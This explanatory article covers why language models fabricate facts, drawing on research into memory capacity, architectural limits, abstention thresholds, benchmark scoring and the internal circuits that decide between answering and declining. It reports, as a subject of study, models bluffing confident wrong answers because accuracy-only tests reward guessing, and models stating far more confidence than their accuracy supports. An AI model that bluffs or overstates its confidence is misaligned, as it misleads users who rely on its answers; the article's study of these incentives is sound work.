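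Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies whose random details no model could work out from a pattern. After enough training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

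Each of their biographies gives a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, all picked at random from fixed lists. Together these choices take about 48 bits, so 14 billion bits would hold roughly 290 million biographies, not counting the space for names. Each biography also gives a work location, but this follows from the employer and takes almost no extra space.

Other measurements differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the added precision stored nothing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own small transformers, in tests with random labels. At 9 bits each, a model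 could hold this many founding years:

| Bits per parameter | 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 billion | 90 billion |
| 2 | 1.6 billion | 220 billion |
| 3.6 | 2.8 billion | 400 billion |

These figures apply to a model that stores nothing else and has had ideal training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures it reached only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a further factor of 20. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model would hold only about 40 million founding years. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address might, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

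Bojie Li tested 201 language models on about 1,300 facts, from famous to very obscure. Among open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved rapidly. Letting a model reason before answering added only about two points on average, which makes sense because facts such as a founding year can't be deduced.

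Limited memory probably doesn't fully explain why the largest models miss some facts. GPT-5.5 scored 83% on this test, and Li very roughly estimates its size at between 1.5 and 15 trillion parameters. Even at 0.8 bits per parameter, a model that size would have room for over 100 billion founding years. Evidently, little of this room is used for obscure facts. During training, a model encounters a fact that appears once in the data far fewer than 100 times, so it may fail to store the fact even when it has plenty of space.

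### Why a short memory leads to fabrication

Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, show why a model that runs short of space may fabricate facts rather than forget some and indicate that it has. They study a model that has to judge whether a statement is on a list of known facts. Every statement not on the list counts as false, so the model never has to guess about truths it hasn't seen.

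Imagine a program that keeps a 10-bit code for each fact and accepts a statement if the codes match. It accepts every fact, but a falsehood also has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching. Guo and Li prove that when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts, no method can do much better. Accepting every fact while wrongly accepting a share ε of the falsehoods takes at least

log₂(1/ε) bits per fact.

If there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the program accepts nearly 1,000 falsehoods per fact when it has 10 bits for each fact, and about one when it has 20. If there are infinitely many falsehoods, rejecting all of them while still accepting some facts would take unlimited memory.

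This means a model needs a lot of memory to distinguish what it has stored from what it hasn't. Storing a person's birthday takes about 8.5 bits. By the same formula, it takes another 10 bits per person to recognise which people are stored while mistaking only one stranger in 1,000 for one of them.

Forgetting can save a lot of this memory. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, consider a model that has R bits per fact and accepts a share α of the facts. It must wrongly accept at least this share of the falsehoods:

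2^(−(R + h(α))/α), where h(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α).

With 10 bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every fact must also accept at least about one in every 1,000 falsehoods. If it accepts only half the facts, this minimum falls to about one in 4 million.

However, training may not favour forgetting. Guo and Li assume that training penalises a model's confidence with log loss, the same kind of penalty that pretraining uses. Under this assumption, a model with limited memory does best by giving every fact the same high confidence and giving some falsehoods that confidence too. Any confidence threshold applied later that admits the facts will therefore also admit those falsehoods.

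Experiments roughly agree with this. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings, and the models assigned some false strings about as much confidence as the true ones. The researchers also fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on book numbers and on random ID numbers. In all twelve runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the theoretical minimum for its level of error. But these models only judged statements, and a chatbot that writes its own answers could behave differently.

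*The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) finds a similar trade-off for models that answer questions. Suppose a model has seen the answers to 100,000 questions, each with ten equally likely answers, but has only 160,000 bits to store them. Each answer takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, so the model could store about 48,000 answers exactly and avoid all errors by declining the other questions.

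If the model must answer every question, the best method is to store all 100,000 answers imprecisely. It then gets about 72,500 right and 27,500 wrong. A developer who counts only correct answers would prefer this second model, even though it makes errors about facts in its training data.

Questions that the model hasn't seen add further errors. If it has seen M of N possible questions, with K possible answers each, and has B bits of memory, then

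error rate ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K).

Here δ* is the lowest possible error rate on seen questions when the model has B/M bits for each. If the 100,000 questions are half of the questions people ask, the minimum error rate is 0.5 × 27.5% + 0.5 × 90%, or about 59%. More training data would reduce the second term but increase the error rate on seen questions, unless memory grows too.

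Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they taught random facts to Qwen3-8B, an open model, by training only a small add-on to the network. Errors on the taught facts rose as the number of facts increased, but with a larger add-on, the model could be taught more facts before errors rose.

General rules can reduce the memory a model needs by letting it derive many answers from one stored fact. But the rules also take up memory, and Xu, Guo and colleagues show that learning them can leave less for arbitrary facts. A model that generalises well can therefore still be poor at telling facts from falsehoods. Search avoids the storage limit by keeping facts outside the model.

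### Errors that come from the design

Some errors occur even when the model has the necessary information and enough capacity to store it. OpenAI's preprint bounds these errors with a "poor model" bound, based on the "is it valid" test. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given design could achieve on that test. The error rate is at least 2 × opt, minus the same small corrections as before.

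The preprint's example is the trigram model, a standard design in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from only the previous two. Suppose it receives two prompts equally often, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", and the possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model must write "her mind" with the same probability q after either one. It then errs with probability 1 − q on the first prompt and q on the second, so its average error rate is one half for any q.

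No amount of training would fix this, but a model whose window includes the first word avoids the problem. Widening the window of such a model is difficult because the data it needs grow exponentially with the number of words.

Transformers process much more of the text, but they have trouble counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other chatbots of early 2025 gave answers as high as 7. One cause is that a transformer receives words as tokens, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and reliably got the correct count of 1. A model that can run code could count the letters with a short program.

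Transformers are also limited in how they can combine facts. In 2024, Binghui Peng, Srini Narayanan and Christos Papadimitriou proved that a single transformer layer can't reliably compose two functions if they cover enough cases. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of many people and asks for one person's maternal grandmother. The model must find that person's mother and then the mother's mother. Within one layer, the parts of the network that pass information between tokens can carry only a limited number of bits. If the list is long enough, those bits are too few to bring the right entry to where the model needs it.

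The proof doesn't cover a full transformer, which has many layers, because later layers can build on what earlier ones find. For deeper models, the three researchers showed only that certain harder compositions are probably impossible, assuming widely believed conjectures about computation. Writing out the reasoning also helps, because once the model has written down the mother's name, it needs only one more lookup to find the grandmother. This can take many steps if the chain of relations is long, and it doesn't help if the model never learned who the mother was.

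### Whether errors compound with every token

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made a broader criticism of models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models can't be made reliably factual without a major redesign.

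The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, whatever came before, but the risk varies widely. In a biography, most tokens are grammar or common phrases, and the risk is in the names and dates. If a 1,000-token biography contains ten risky facts and the model has a 1% chance of error on each, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time.

The formula also treats every mistake as final, but a model that reasons in writing can correct its errors. Suppose that at each step, correct reasoning has a 1% chance of going wrong, and wrong reasoning has a 10% chance of being corrected. The probability that the reasoning is wrong then levels off at 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, however long it continues. DeepSeek-R1's success with letters is hard to reconcile with the original formula, under which 300 tokens with a 1% risk each would end correctly only 5% of the time.

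A model can correct an error only if it has some way to detect it. It can check its spelling of a word, but rereading a stranger's birthday won't show whether the date is right. This may be why reasoning helped so little with the obscure facts in Li's test.

Most fundamentally, writing token by token doesn't force a model to make errors at all. As OpenAI noted, any probability distribution over texts is a product of next-token probabilities:

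P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁).

This also holds for a source that writes only true statements. A model that reproduced the source's next-token probabilities exactly would have e = 0 at every step, but those probabilities are difficult to compute. If a model must begin its answer with "yes" or "no", it has to solve the whole problem before it writes the first token. It can avoid this by reasoning before it answers, while still writing one token at a time.

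LeCun's formula is more realistic if n stands for the number of independent claims instead of tokens. At the 4.5% error rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-5's claims, a response with eight independent claims would be entirely correct only 69% of the time. But a human writer with the same error rate would do no better, so this isn't a fault of writing token by token.

### What a new architecture could change

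| Source of error | Would it affect any learner? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal argument | Any computable model, at an unknown rate | Abstention, outside knowledge |
| Undecidable questions | Any program that must always answer | Abstention on hard cases |
| Conditions unlike the past | Yes, including people | Abstention, new data |
| Limited storage | Anything with a finite memory | More parameters, search, abstention |
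| Composition within one layer | No | More layers, written steps |
| Tokens that hide letters | No | Spelling words out, running code |
| Compounding token errors | No, unless mistakes are final | Self-correction, outside checks |

A new architecture could remove the problems with letters and composition, for instance by reading individual characters or looping over its own intermediate results. It might also store more bits per parameter, or devote more of its capacity to rare facts. But it would still need to store or look up each arbitrary fact.

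The calibration bound doesn't depend on the transformer, so it would also apply to any new base model that matched its training text as closely as today's models do.

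## Fabricated answers against withheld answers: how scoring sets the balance

A model can avoid many of the errors described so far, whatever their cause, by abstaining. But abstaining more often usually means withholding some answers it would have got right. How often it should abstain depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### The abstention threshold

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns on average

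p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means p × (1 + L) > L. The model should therefore answer only if

p > t, where t = L/(1 + L).

| Cost of a wrong answer, L | Threshold, t | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Always guess |
| 1 | 50% | Answer if more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 75% | Answer if at least three times as likely right as wrong |
| 9 | 90% | Answer if at least nine times as likely right as wrong |

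(The 2025 preprint from OpenAI gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. This is a misprint, since its own formula for the penalty, t/(1 − t), gives 3.)

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to C. K. Chow, who in 1970 studied when a recognition system should reject an input instead of classifying it. Some exams work the same way. The SAT, a US college admissions test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer on five-choice questions. That penalty put t at 0.25/1.25, or 20%, which is the chance that a random guess is right, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

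Researchers write the same rule on different scales. Kalai and colleagues give t points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer, because they find this easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worthwhile only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best policy is the same on all three scales.

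### An example with 100 questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions, 20 at each of five levels of confidence: 95%, 80%, 60%, 30% and 5%. Its confidence is calibrated, so it would get 19 of the first 20 questions right, 16 of the next 20, and so on.

| Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrongful abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 47 | 13 | 40 | 7 |
| 75% | 35 | 5 | 60 | 19 |
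| 90% | 19 | 1 | 80 | 35 |

Raising the threshold reduces wrong answers, but each further increase loses more correct answers per error avoided. Going from 50% to 75% avoids 8 errors and loses 12 correct answers, or 1.5 for each error avoided. Going from 75% to 90% avoids 4 errors and loses 16 correct answers, or 4 for each error avoided. If a wrong answer loses three points, only the first increase raises the score.

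Changing the threshold only moves the model along this curve. To improve the whole curve, the model needs better knowledge or better estimates of its own confidence. Suppose it learns more about the 20 questions on which it was 60% confident, and its confidence and accuracy on them both rise to 95%. At the 90% threshold it now gets 38 right and 2 wrong, compared with the original model's 35 right and 5 wrong at the 75% threshold.

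Better confidence estimates can help just as much, even if the model learns no new facts. Suppose they separated the 12 of its 60% guesses that were right from the 8 that were wrong. At the 75% threshold, the model would then give 47 correct answers instead of 35, still with 5 errors. If the estimates did this for every question, it would give 54 correct answers, with no errors or wrongful abstentions.

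Calibration alone doesn't provide this ability. A model that was 54% confident about every question would be calibrated, like the forecaster who announces the yearly average every day, but it would answer every question at a threshold of 50% and none at 75%.

Overconfidence lowers a model's score more when the penalty is high. With L = 9, the original model scores 19 − 9 = 10 points. If it assigned 95% confidence to the guesses that are right only 60% of the time, it would answer those too, gaining 12 points and losing 72. Its total would be −50, which is worse than never answering.

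### Why accuracy-only tests reward guessing

A test that counts only correct answers has no penalty for wrong ones (L = 0), so any guess with some chance of being right is better than abstaining. A model that guesses 3,650 birthdays it doesn't know will get about ten right, which is ten more than if it had admitted it didn't know them.

Kalai and colleagues prove that, whatever the model believes, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining on any question that scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. There are finitely many plausible answers and at least one is correct, so at least one must have a chance above zero of being correct, while abstaining always scores 0. The same is true for a model that can search the web, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search fails.

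The proof doesn't apply where "I don't know" is the correct answer. For example, one test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct answer is that nobody can tell.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common accuracy-only grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, software repairs graded pass or fail by tests, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. On that scale, "I don't know" might score only 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair response containing some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

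Automatic grading adds a further incentive to bluff, because language models used as graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers as correct.

Kalai and colleagues infer that these tests keep models hallucinating, because developers use the scores to choose data, methods and models. The incentive is real, but its effect on developers is harder to establish. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini although it scored two points below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a lower accuracy score doesn't always stop a developer from releasing a more cautious model.

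### What a consistency check costs in correct answers

In the *Nature* experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a simple remedy for fabricated answers. In February 2026, they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It returned the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

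They published each model's average score at penalties of 0 and 1. The first score is the share of correct answers, and the second is that share minus the share of wrong answers, so the difference between the two is the share of wrong answers. All figures are rounded, so the last column is approximate, especially for Claude.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Errors avoided per correct answer lost |
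|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 4.3 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 3.3 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy. But if each wrong answer loses more than about half a point, all four models score higher with the check than without it. For GPT-5, the break-even penalty is about a quarter of a point. Few people who want facts would set the penalty for a false answer that low.

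After the check, 9% to 20% of all questions still had a wrong answer, because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, found a similar weakness in a filter for three older OpenAI models. The filter combined three signals: how well three answers agreed, whether the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded, and how much of the answer appeared in the supplied text. When two supplied sources contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini often answered consistently from one of them, so the filter let through an unjustified answer on seven of ten questions.

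### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't adjust its caution to a hidden penalty for wrong answers. Anthropic has used a "net score" that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. No single threshold suits every question, because a made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could be dangerous.

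Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubric" questions, which state the scoring next to the question. For a threshold of 75%, the instructions tell the model to abstain if it is less than 75% likely to be correct, and that abstaining earns 75% of the credit. For a threshold of zero, they tell it never to abstain. OpenAI's preprint recommends adding such instructions to established benchmarks instead of creating more specialised hallucination tests, which leaderboards could ignore.

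Stating the penalty improved the scores even without the consistency check. With L = 1, the average scores were:

| Model | No change | Check only | Stated penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Kalai and colleagues also report that, with open rubrics, the remedy no longer lowers accuracy. At a penalty of zero, it raised accuracy by one or two points for every model. But abstaining would have been pointless in that case, so the remedy was changed to have the model choose the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The result shows that a developer can use two answers to improve accuracy or to reduce errors, depending on the instructions, but not that one fixed procedure does both.

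Telling a model never to abstain also shows how many correct answers it was withholding. This instruction raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 37% to 46%. Claude had abstained on a third of the questions, so it could apparently have answered more than a quarter of those correctly. Those abstentions were wrongful, but not necessarily bad decisions. If Claude couldn't tell which of its guesses were right, each had only about a 27% chance of being correct, and abstaining was the better choice at any penalty for a wrong answer above about 0.4.

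The same instruction reversed the accuracy ranking of two smaller models. In the *Nature* tests, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right under ordinary conditions and o4-mini got 20.6%, although o4-mini made almost four times as many errors. When both had to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini therefore had slightly more knowledge, but it had scored lower under ordinary conditions because it abstained on 63% of the questions. Its extra guesses produced nearly ten wrong answers for each correct one.

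At penalties of 3 and 9, all four large models had negative scores without the check, so abstaining every time would have scored higher. A score can be negative only if the model's accuracy on the questions it answers is below the threshold. Even when instructed to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, the models were right on less than 90% of the questions they answered. Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence.

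### Whether models follow a stated threshold

These four models generally abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but models in other tests responded much less. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models abstained at almost the same low rate whatever the penalty. Instructing them to use their own confidence when deciding made almost no difference. One possible reason is that the *Nature* prompts stated the threshold, while a model given only the penalty has to work it out.

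Wang and colleagues then used a simple program to decide whether each model should answer or abstain, by comparing the model's stated confidence with the correct threshold. This improved every model's score. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a normalised scale, and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models remained below zero, the score for always abstaining, because their stated confidence was much too high. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, and the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 percentage points.

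Poor self-knowledge only partly explains why models fail to follow a confidence threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and in one experiment told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct. A model that followed the threshold would give an answer with an 80% chance of being right when the threshold was 50% and withhold it when the threshold was 90%. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the threshold to 1 for following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04.

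The wording of the prompt had a far larger effect. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly reacting to the words "I abstain", so a tester who looked only at their abstention rate could wrongly conclude that they were taking the penalty into account.

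Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, after using questions with known answers to correct the models' confidence. This worked well at a threshold of 50% when those questions came from the test itself. When they came from a different set, it did worse at 75% than the "I abstain" line. A developer who relies on an outside threshold would therefore need to check the correction on the kinds of questions users ask.

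Telling a model to say "I don't know" when uncertain doesn't specify how uncertain it must be, and the results vary widely. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, gave this instruction to GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects. After each abstention, they made the model guess to see which answers it had withheld. The instruction cut the share of its answers that were wrong from 53% to 22%, but the model gave only 47% of the answers it would have got right. A small Llama model given the same instruction answered 0.2% of the questions.

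Their own method asks the model for a confidence score, gives it some principles of honesty, and tells it that a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and abstaining earns 0.4. Under this scoring, the model should answer only when it is more than 70% likely to be right. With this method, GPT-5 mini answered 81% of the questions it would have got right, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong, so it was still answering too often for a 70% threshold.

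Zong and colleagues prefer this method because it separates right answers from wrong ones better. Judging by their figures, however, the better choice depends on L. Out of 100 questions, the plain instruction produced about 23 correct answers and 6 wrong ones, while announcing the payoffs produced about 36 correct and 20 wrong. The plain instruction therefore scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about one point.

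### Objections from usefulness and cost

The engineer Wei Xing objected in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users may leave a chatbot that often declines to answer. This worry is understandable given the abstention rates of 30–49% in the *Nature* experiment, but SimpleQA is a deliberately hard test and most people's questions are easier.

The decision rule can take account of this cost. If abstaining costs a points instead of nothing, the threshold becomes

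t = (L − a)/(1 + L).

With L = 3 and a = 1, for example, the threshold drops from 75% to 50%. The objection is thus a reason to lower the threshold, but the threshold disappears only if giving no answer is as bad as giving a wrong one.

The objection is stronger when applied to developers' incentives. A user notices every "I don't know" immediately but may never discover that a confident answer was false. A company that measures satisfaction after each conversation could therefore set its confidence threshold lower than its users would want if they knew about every error. Better benchmarks would not remove this commercial pressure. They would help most with customers such as hospitals and law firms, for whom an undetected mistake can be expensive.

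Another objection is that users rarely state a threshold, and Kalai and colleagues concede that questions without one are more realistic. A company that builds a medical or legal service can put a threshold in its standing instructions to the model, but in everyday use the model must judge for itself how serious an error would be. A good score on open-rubric questions doesn't show that it can. Kalai and colleagues suggest that tests with unstated penalties, chosen to suit each question, could measure this skill, though people would have to agree on how harmful each error is.

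Checking answers also takes more computing power, because the consistency check needs two answers and a comparison, while an ordinary reply needs only one answer. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,778.56 on their experiment, or roughly three cents per question for each model and set of instructions. That is little for a question about a drug dose but a lot for a free service with hundreds of millions of users. A service could limit the expense by checking only answers that matter or seem doubtful. Stating a penalty is much cheaper because it adds only a sentence or two to the prompt, but the tests above show that models may not act on it.

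### Hedging and omission in long answers

The rule so far treats an answer as entirely right or wrong, which works badly for a biography. If a biography contains 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, there is a 36% chance that all of them are true. With a threshold of 50%, a model that counted any false claim as a failure would decline to write the biography, even though 19 of the 20 claims would typically be true.

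It makes more sense to apply the threshold to each claim and leave out those that fall below it. The model can also make a doubtful claim less specific, which *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) calls selective abstraction. The paper gives the example of Google's chatbot Bard, which said the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. That was wrong by nearly two decades, but the less specific claim that the telescope had taken pictures of such a planet would have been true.

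Suppose a model is 60% sure of a person's exact birthday and 95% sure that it falls in autumn. Let the exact date be worth 1 point if true and "in the autumn" half a point, and let either cost L if false. The average scores are then:

| L | Exact date | "In the autumn" | Omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 0.48 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | **0.43** | 0 |
| 3 | −0.60 | **0.33** | 0 |
| 9 | −3.00 | **0.03** | 0 |

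The exact date is the best choice only when the penalty for errors is small. The vaguer claim is best over a wide range of penalties, and omission is best only when L is above 9.5. A test that accepts only the exact date gives a model no reason to offer the vaguer answer, even though many readers would find it useful.

A model can also hedge. Writing "probably 30 September" lets readers apply their own threshold, since they know how much harm a mistake would do them. But hedges inform readers only if claims marked "probably" are true more often than those marked "possibly", and a model that hedges every sentence gives no guidance. Some readers also ignore hedges. Exact probabilities can sound unnatural, as in OpenAI's example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't reward good hedging.

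To account for omissions, evaluators distinguish factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, from factual recall, the share of the relevant facts that the answer includes. Suppose each of the 100 questions in the example stands for one fact that a complete report should contain. As the threshold rises from 0% to 90%, precision increases from 54% to 95%, while recall falls from 54% to 19%. Scoring on precision alone would therefore rank the least complete report highest.

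Most early tests of long answers measured only precision, according to *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025). Some later ones compared the number of supported facts with a fixed target. This rewards length up to a point but doesn't check whether the answer contains the facts needed to answer the question.

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) instead built lists of reference facts from outside sources and looked for them in the models' answers. Current models did substantially better on precision than on recall. They also covered the most important facts better than the full set, so at least some of the missing material was minor. As with GPT-5's lower count of correct claims, the gap between precision and recall could reflect caution or brevity. To separate the two, a tester could ask the same model for a complete answer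 under different stated penalties and see which true facts disappear.

Checking an answer against even a good list of facts can miss some failures. In an example from *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), an answer about how an everyday object reached its modern form could include every milestone and still mislead the reader by putting them in the wrong order. The paper's benchmark, GAMUT, therefore also records how important each fact is and how the facts relate to one another.

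## How a model decides to answer or decline, and what training changes

A stated penalty can influence a model only through the computations in its network that determine whether it answers or declines. Researchers can now trace parts of these computations and alter them while the model runs. Developers also change them, less precisely, whenever they train the model further.

### Declining by default

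Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) studies the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 chatbot model. The researchers broke this activity down into features, patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features strengthen or suppress one another. They found that when someone asks the model a question, one group of features pushes it by default to reply that it doesn't have enough information. The model answers only if something suppresses this default.

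The model declines to answer by default, but features for a known person suppress this tendency. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it therefore answers basketball. It declines the same question about Michael Batkin, whose name is unfamiliar. To test this explanation, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model then replied, quite consistently, that he plays chess.

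The same misfire can happen without any interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features in the Karpathy case, the model eventually declined to answer that question too.

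On this account, the model treats familiarity with a name as a sign that it has the answer. This shortcut is likely to fail when the name is common in the training text but the fact asked about is rare.

Post-training seems to have created the default. When the researchers dropped the conversation format and gave the same model the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with pickleball, as a base model would. However, this evidence comes from a few prompts in one model. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that it takes a person a few hours to understand what the method shows for a single prompt.

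### Strengthening the signals to abstain

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined the decision to answer or decline in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half of the questions had no answer, either because nobody knows it or because the supplied text didn't contain it.

They measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. At that point every possible token has a score, called a logit, which the model converts into a probability. The measure is

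margin = highest logit of a token that begins an answer − highest logit of a token that begins a refusal.

Seventeen tokens, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown", counted as the beginning of a refusal. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so the most likely opening of an answer was about 26 times as probable as the most likely opening of a refusal. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or refused.

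The researchers then searched for the parts of each network that control the margin. These were typically about 5% of the network's parts, and each promoted either answering or abstaining. In every model, the parts that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Support for answering built up over roughly the first 80% of the layers. The push towards abstaining came only after that and was often too weak to reverse the decision.

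Nguyen and colleagues tested the two groups by multiplying the outputs of one group at a time. When they strengthened the abstention parts to up to three times their normal level, false answers to unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but refusals of answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering parts had the opposite effect on both rates.

| | Answerable questions answered | Unanswerable questions declined | Discrimination |
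|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 68.0% | 70.4% | 38 |
| Stronger abstention parts | 58.5% | 80.3% | 39 |
| Stronger answering parts | 79.0% | 58.2% | 37 |
| Small network that reads both groups | 87.3% | 75.5% | 63 |

The last column adds the two percentages and subtracts 100, so a model that declined at random would score zero. Strengthening either group barely changed this score, so the intervention worked like a change in threshold, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. The study recorded whether a model answered but not whether the answer was right, so some of the ten answers lost per hundred answerable questions would have been wrong anyway.

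At ten to 1,000 times normal strength, even the reduction in false answers disappeared in most models. Qwen 3.5 9B's rate of false answers fell from 12.7% to 6.7% at three times normal strength but was back at 12.7% at ten times. Eight of the ten models ended up close to their starting rates. The two Gemma models were the exceptions, with rates at 1,000 times down from 43.3% to 30.7% and from 27.9% to 10.8%.

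The explanation lies in a step called normalisation. A transformer keeps a running total of the signals from all its parts, and before each layer uses this total, the network rescales it to a standard size. If R is the total so far, h is the output of one part and α is the multiplier, then for a very large α

normalise(R + α × h) ≈ normalise(h).

The size of the multiplier drops out, which is why 100 times and 1,000 times gave almost identical results. R also drops out, along with everything the network had computed about the question. Only the direction of the strengthened signal remains, and in most models that alone did not produce a refusal. In contrast, strengthening the answering parts to an extreme eliminated nearly all refusals of answerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention parts can correct a decision but can't produce one by themselves.

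This conclusion needs some caution because a network whose signals are 1,000 times too strong is in a state that never occurs in normal use. The label "abstention-promoting" is also imprecise, since the sorting method can apply it to a part that pushes the model towards answering every question, as long as it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones.

Removing the abstention parts made the models answer more often, but the margin still ranked answerable questions above unanswerable ones nearly as well as before. Removing the answering parts made this ranking worse in every model. In Qwen 3.5 4B, the probability that a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one fell from 0.73 to 0.40, which is worse than chance. The answering parts therefore carry most of the information about which questions have answers.

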